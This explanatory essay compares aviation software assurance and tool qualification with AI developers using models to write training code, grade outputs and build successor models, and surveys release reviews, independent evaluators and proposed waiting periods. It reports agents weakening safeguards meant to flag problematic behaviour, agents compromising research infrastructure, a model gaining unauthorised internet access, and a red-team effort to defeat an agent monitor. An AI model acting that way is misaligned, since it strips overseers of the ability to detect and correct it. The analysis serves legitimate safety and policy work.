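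But a small number of learned values can have a large effect. SEAL used adapters for its updates and still forgot earlier passages. The F-15's Gen 2 networks had only 23 weights, and they made the aircraft oscillate.

The second restriction is a norm limit, which caps the overall size of the update, as the ball does. Suppose a model refuses a request because "Sorry" scores 5 as the first word of its answer and "Sure" scores 3. If an update within the limit can change any score by at most 0.5, "Sorry" will still score at least 4.5 and "Sure" at most 3.5. If the scores start at 5 and 4.4, the same limit no longer guarantees that "Sorry" stays ahead. Even in the first case, the guarantee covers only one word of one answer, and only if the model always picks the highest-scoring word.

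| | Roll controller | Small adapter | Norm limit on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values | One | Thousands to millions | Any number |
| Model of what it acts on | An equation for the aircraft | None for users and their requests | None for users and their requests |
| What engineers can show in advance | The aircraft is stable for every permitted value, if its behaviour stays within a known limit | Which weights can change | How far certain outputs can move, if the estimate of *L* is right |

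Scrivens tried the ball on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an adapter of about 1.26 million weights and an estimated *L*. In a first run of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside a ball, and the other 42 passed a fresh safety test of ten hostile prompts. In a second run, which used 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 versions tested failed, and the final model failed one prompt. The ball can preserve only the property that the safety test measures. In an earlier experiment with GPT-2, that property was how well the model predicted ordinary text, which has little to do with harm.

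Computing a proven *L* for a large language model is still an open problem. Using a formula for the sensitivity of each layer, Scrivens estimated that only about two training steps would fit inside the ball for a network of this size. Someone would then have to verify the model again, which for a language model means going back to the kind of imperfect test that the ball was supposed to replace.

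## AI developers whose models help build the next model

The models in the previous section changed their own weights in small experiments. At the largest AI companies, by contrast, models write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models, while people choose what to train and decide whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

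OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents complete research tasks without help. The table shows the results as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
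| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

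AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make the coding ten times as fast. The project still takes 64% as long as before, because the other work has not sped up.

### Replacing a model instead of editing it

When one model helps train another, its own weights stay the same. The new model is a separate set of weights, which the developer can label, store and test before anyone uses it. In the FAA's terms, both are learned AI. The main objection to self-modifying code is that the running program is no longer the one that was tested. This objection therefore does not apply to the released model as it does to agents that edit themselves.

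During the reinforcement learning part of training, the model acts and learns at the same time. If its tasks involve running programs on a network, it could do damage before there is a finished version to test, so developers have to contain it during training.

A fault can also pass from one model to the next. Programmers have long known a version of this problem, because many compilers are written in the language they compile, and each version compiles its successor. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler could insert a hidden back door into other programs and copy the same trick into every later compiler. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in the later compilers' source code.

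An AI model that tolerates some kind of cheating could similarly pass that tolerance on to the next model through the training examples it writes. Engineers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated compiler and comparing the results byte by byte. Two AI models trained with different tools would have different weights even if both were sound, so developers can only compare how the models behave.

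### Qualifying a tool or checking its output

Aircraft developers also use software to make software. DO-330, published alongside DO-178C in 2011, covers these tools. A tool needs qualification only if it removes, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

A team that uses a program to turn design diagrams into source code can review and test the generated code as if a person had written it, in which case the program needs no qualification. Alternatively, the team can qualify the program and skip some of those checks.

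DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest. The level depends on what an undetected tool error could do and on the design assurance level of the aircraft software:

| What an undetected tool error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also relies on the tool to drop other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
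| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The code generator belongs in the top row. A program that measures test coverage belongs in the bottom row because at worst it misses a gap that somebody else left in the tests. An analysis tool moves from the bottom row to the middle row if, for example, it shows that no calculation can overflow and the team therefore leaves out the code for handling overflows.

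TQL-5 mainly requires the team to state what it needs the tool to do and show that the tool does it in the team's own setting. TQL-1 requires much the same evidence for the tool's code as DO-178C requires for level A software, including MC/DC. Qualification applies to one version and use of the tool, so a new version needs a fresh assessment.

A language model that writes code could not come close to meeting TQL-1. As with the fuel gauge's network, nobody can trace its weights to requirements, and test coverage of its program reveals little about what it will write. DO-178B was stricter, allowing qualification only for deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input. Language models normally generate text partly at random. Developers can turn off the randomness, but a small change in the wording of a request may still produce a different program.

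### A model that writes training code

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a filter that removes documents about dangerous pathogens from the next model's training data. The model makes a mistake, and the filter skips scanned documents.

An engineer can still check the filter by reading its code, planting 1,000 known documents in the data, some of them scans, and counting how many the filter removes. These checks don't depend on trusting the model that wrote the filter, so under DO-330's logic the model would not need qualification.

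But with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, researchers who spent all their time checking would have about two and a half hours for each agent-workday. If they stop checking the filter, the model becomes a tool in the top row of the table. The developer, which had been relying on no evidence about the model, would then need the strictest kind, and a record of mostly good code would not be enough.

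A sensible developer would match its checks to the harm a mistake could do, as aviation does with its safety levels. A mistake in the pathogen filter could give the next model dangerous knowledge, so people could check the filter thoroughly. They could leave scripts that draw charts to the agents, since a mistake there is only a nuisance.

Correct training code does not guarantee a safe model. Training is in effect another tool, one that turns code and data into weights, and nobody can review those weights line by line. So developers have to test the finished model, and they increasingly use AI for that as well.

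### A model that also grades the result

Verification tools get a lower qualification level because they cause harm only if someone makes an error and the tool misses it. This reasoning is much weaker when the same model does the work and checks it.

Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one training program in 100. If a separate reviewer misses 5% of these mistakes, one program in 2,000 is faulty and gets through. If the model instead reviews its own work and misses 60% of them because it misunderstands the task the same way both times, the rate is about one in 170. Using a different model as the reviewer would help only if it made different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

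Under DO-330, a tool's functions can have different qualification levels only if the team can show that the functions are protected from one another. Otherwise the whole tool needs the strictest of those levels. A model that uses the same weights to write training code and grade the result has no such protection.

In reinforcement learning, a grader can introduce errors as well as miss them. If it gives full marks to confident wrong answers, training makes the next model produce more of them. The grader therefore belongs in the top row of the table, even though it looks like a verification tool. To catch its mistakes, developers need some tests that the model neither wrote nor grades, such as problems whose answers people have checked.

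### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's procedure partly resembles change control in aviation and under IEC 61508, where people assess each change before the new version enters service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by company staff, and public release, with a review between stages. Frontier models train without live internet access. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

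Aviation also introduces new aircraft in stages. Test pilots fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, which does not allow paying passengers. These limits keep most of the danger away from the public until there is evidence that the aircraft is safe. Internal use of an AI model carries a risk that test flights do not, because staff may use the model to build its successor. By the time reviewers find a fault in the public release review, the model may already have written some of its successor's training code.

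OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

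A safety case also has to concern a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". An aircraft's fuel gauge has a narrow context, but a general-purpose model used across a research department has hundreds, and its developer may not know all of them.

Change control has to cover the monitoring software too. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In an aircraft project, such safeguards would have their own baseline, and nobody could change them without an impact analysis. Also in October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee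 and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

### Who is independent, and who can refuse

DO-178C requires independent reviewers, but they can work for the same company as the author, so an AI developer could meet that requirement with a separate internal team. Aviation also has an authority that can withhold approval.

Even in aviation, the separation is imperfect, because the FAA delegates much of the detailed checking to manufacturers' employees. Congress tightened this system by law after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But the FAA can still refuse a certificate, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without one.

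Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the committee can halt releases, and quotes court testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

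Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and the team will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

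| Who reviews the model | Works for the developer? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No, it makes recommendations |
| The safety committee of OpenAI's board | It is part of the board | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | No | No, but it can publish its findings |
| An aviation authority, for comparison | No | Yes |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them, so readers know what they are taking on trust. An aviation authority also keeps a manufacturer's confidential data from the public, but it has seen the data and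 decides whether to approve the product.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

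METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic, judging in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. This is some evidence that METR judges independently, but it lacks a regulator's power. An aviation authority that found a safety argument inadequate would withhold approval until the manufacturer improved it, whereas METR could only publish a critical review.

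So far, most pauses have been the developers' own decisions. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These costly pauses show that a developer can act on safety evidence, although both followed an incident.

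### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

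In aviation's terms, the wait would give developers time to examine a new tool before relying on it. If testers ran 1,000 realistic tasks a day and saw no dangerous action, the rule used earlier for failure-free tests would support a rate below about one in 4,700 tasks after 14 days and one in 30,000 after 90. More computers could produce the same numbers sooner, but people need the extra weeks to investigate odd results and look for problems that the tests do not cover. The wait only delays the model's use if nobody can extend it when the results are bad.

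Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company has delayed the first phase of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

If a developer trains a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait before using each one to help with research would still leave 106 days of use, or 88% of the time. A 90-day wait would leave 30 days, or 25%.

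In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and imagines a runaway process in which AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, and waiting 90 days for each would add about a year and a half. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks even that would be too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that a delay this long would require an agreement with China. Lifland therefore wants governments to pause AI research first and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

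A wait may also slow research less than its length suggests, because the developer can carry on with older models. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The restriction could still serve its purpose of containing Astra, but a rule meant to slow overall progress would have to allow for such shifts.

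### Thresholds and minimum safeguards

Any rule about a "much stronger" model needs a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a project on thresholds, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contains one for AI that improves AI. One sign of its "Critical" level is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

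Developers can measure a fivefold speedup in research only after it has lasted for months. Aircraft engineers can set a safety level before they write any software, because they can work out what would happen if the fuel gauge failed. AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after they train it. They could use earlier signs, such as the share of research tasks that agents complete unaided, but that share also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

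*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for the time when agents do much of the research:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, even if AI does the work.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
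- They should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic new capabilities.
- They should protect their software from theft.

Only the item on understanding resembles tool qualification, and it may be the hardest to maintain. When agents do three times as much work as people, someone has to decide which details are critical enough that a person must follow them. The wait and these safeguards complement each other, because extra weeks won't much help people who no longer understand how the model was made.

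### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

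The newsletter writer saanyaojha raises the same worry in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* about Amodei's earlier proposal for government tests modelled on aircraft certification. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and former regulators, while smaller ones would struggle with the cost. But the writer finds it stranger still to let a company decide for itself whether to release a dangerous model, since nobody lets Boeing carry passengers just because it has written an essay about its safety culture.

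The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost a similar amount whatever a company's size, so they would burden small developers most, unless the law applied only to developers with frontier models. The waiting period would mainly affect the developer with the strongest model, and would give its competitors time to catch up. A 90-day rule would therefore set Anthropic back significantly while it was in the lead, much more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself.
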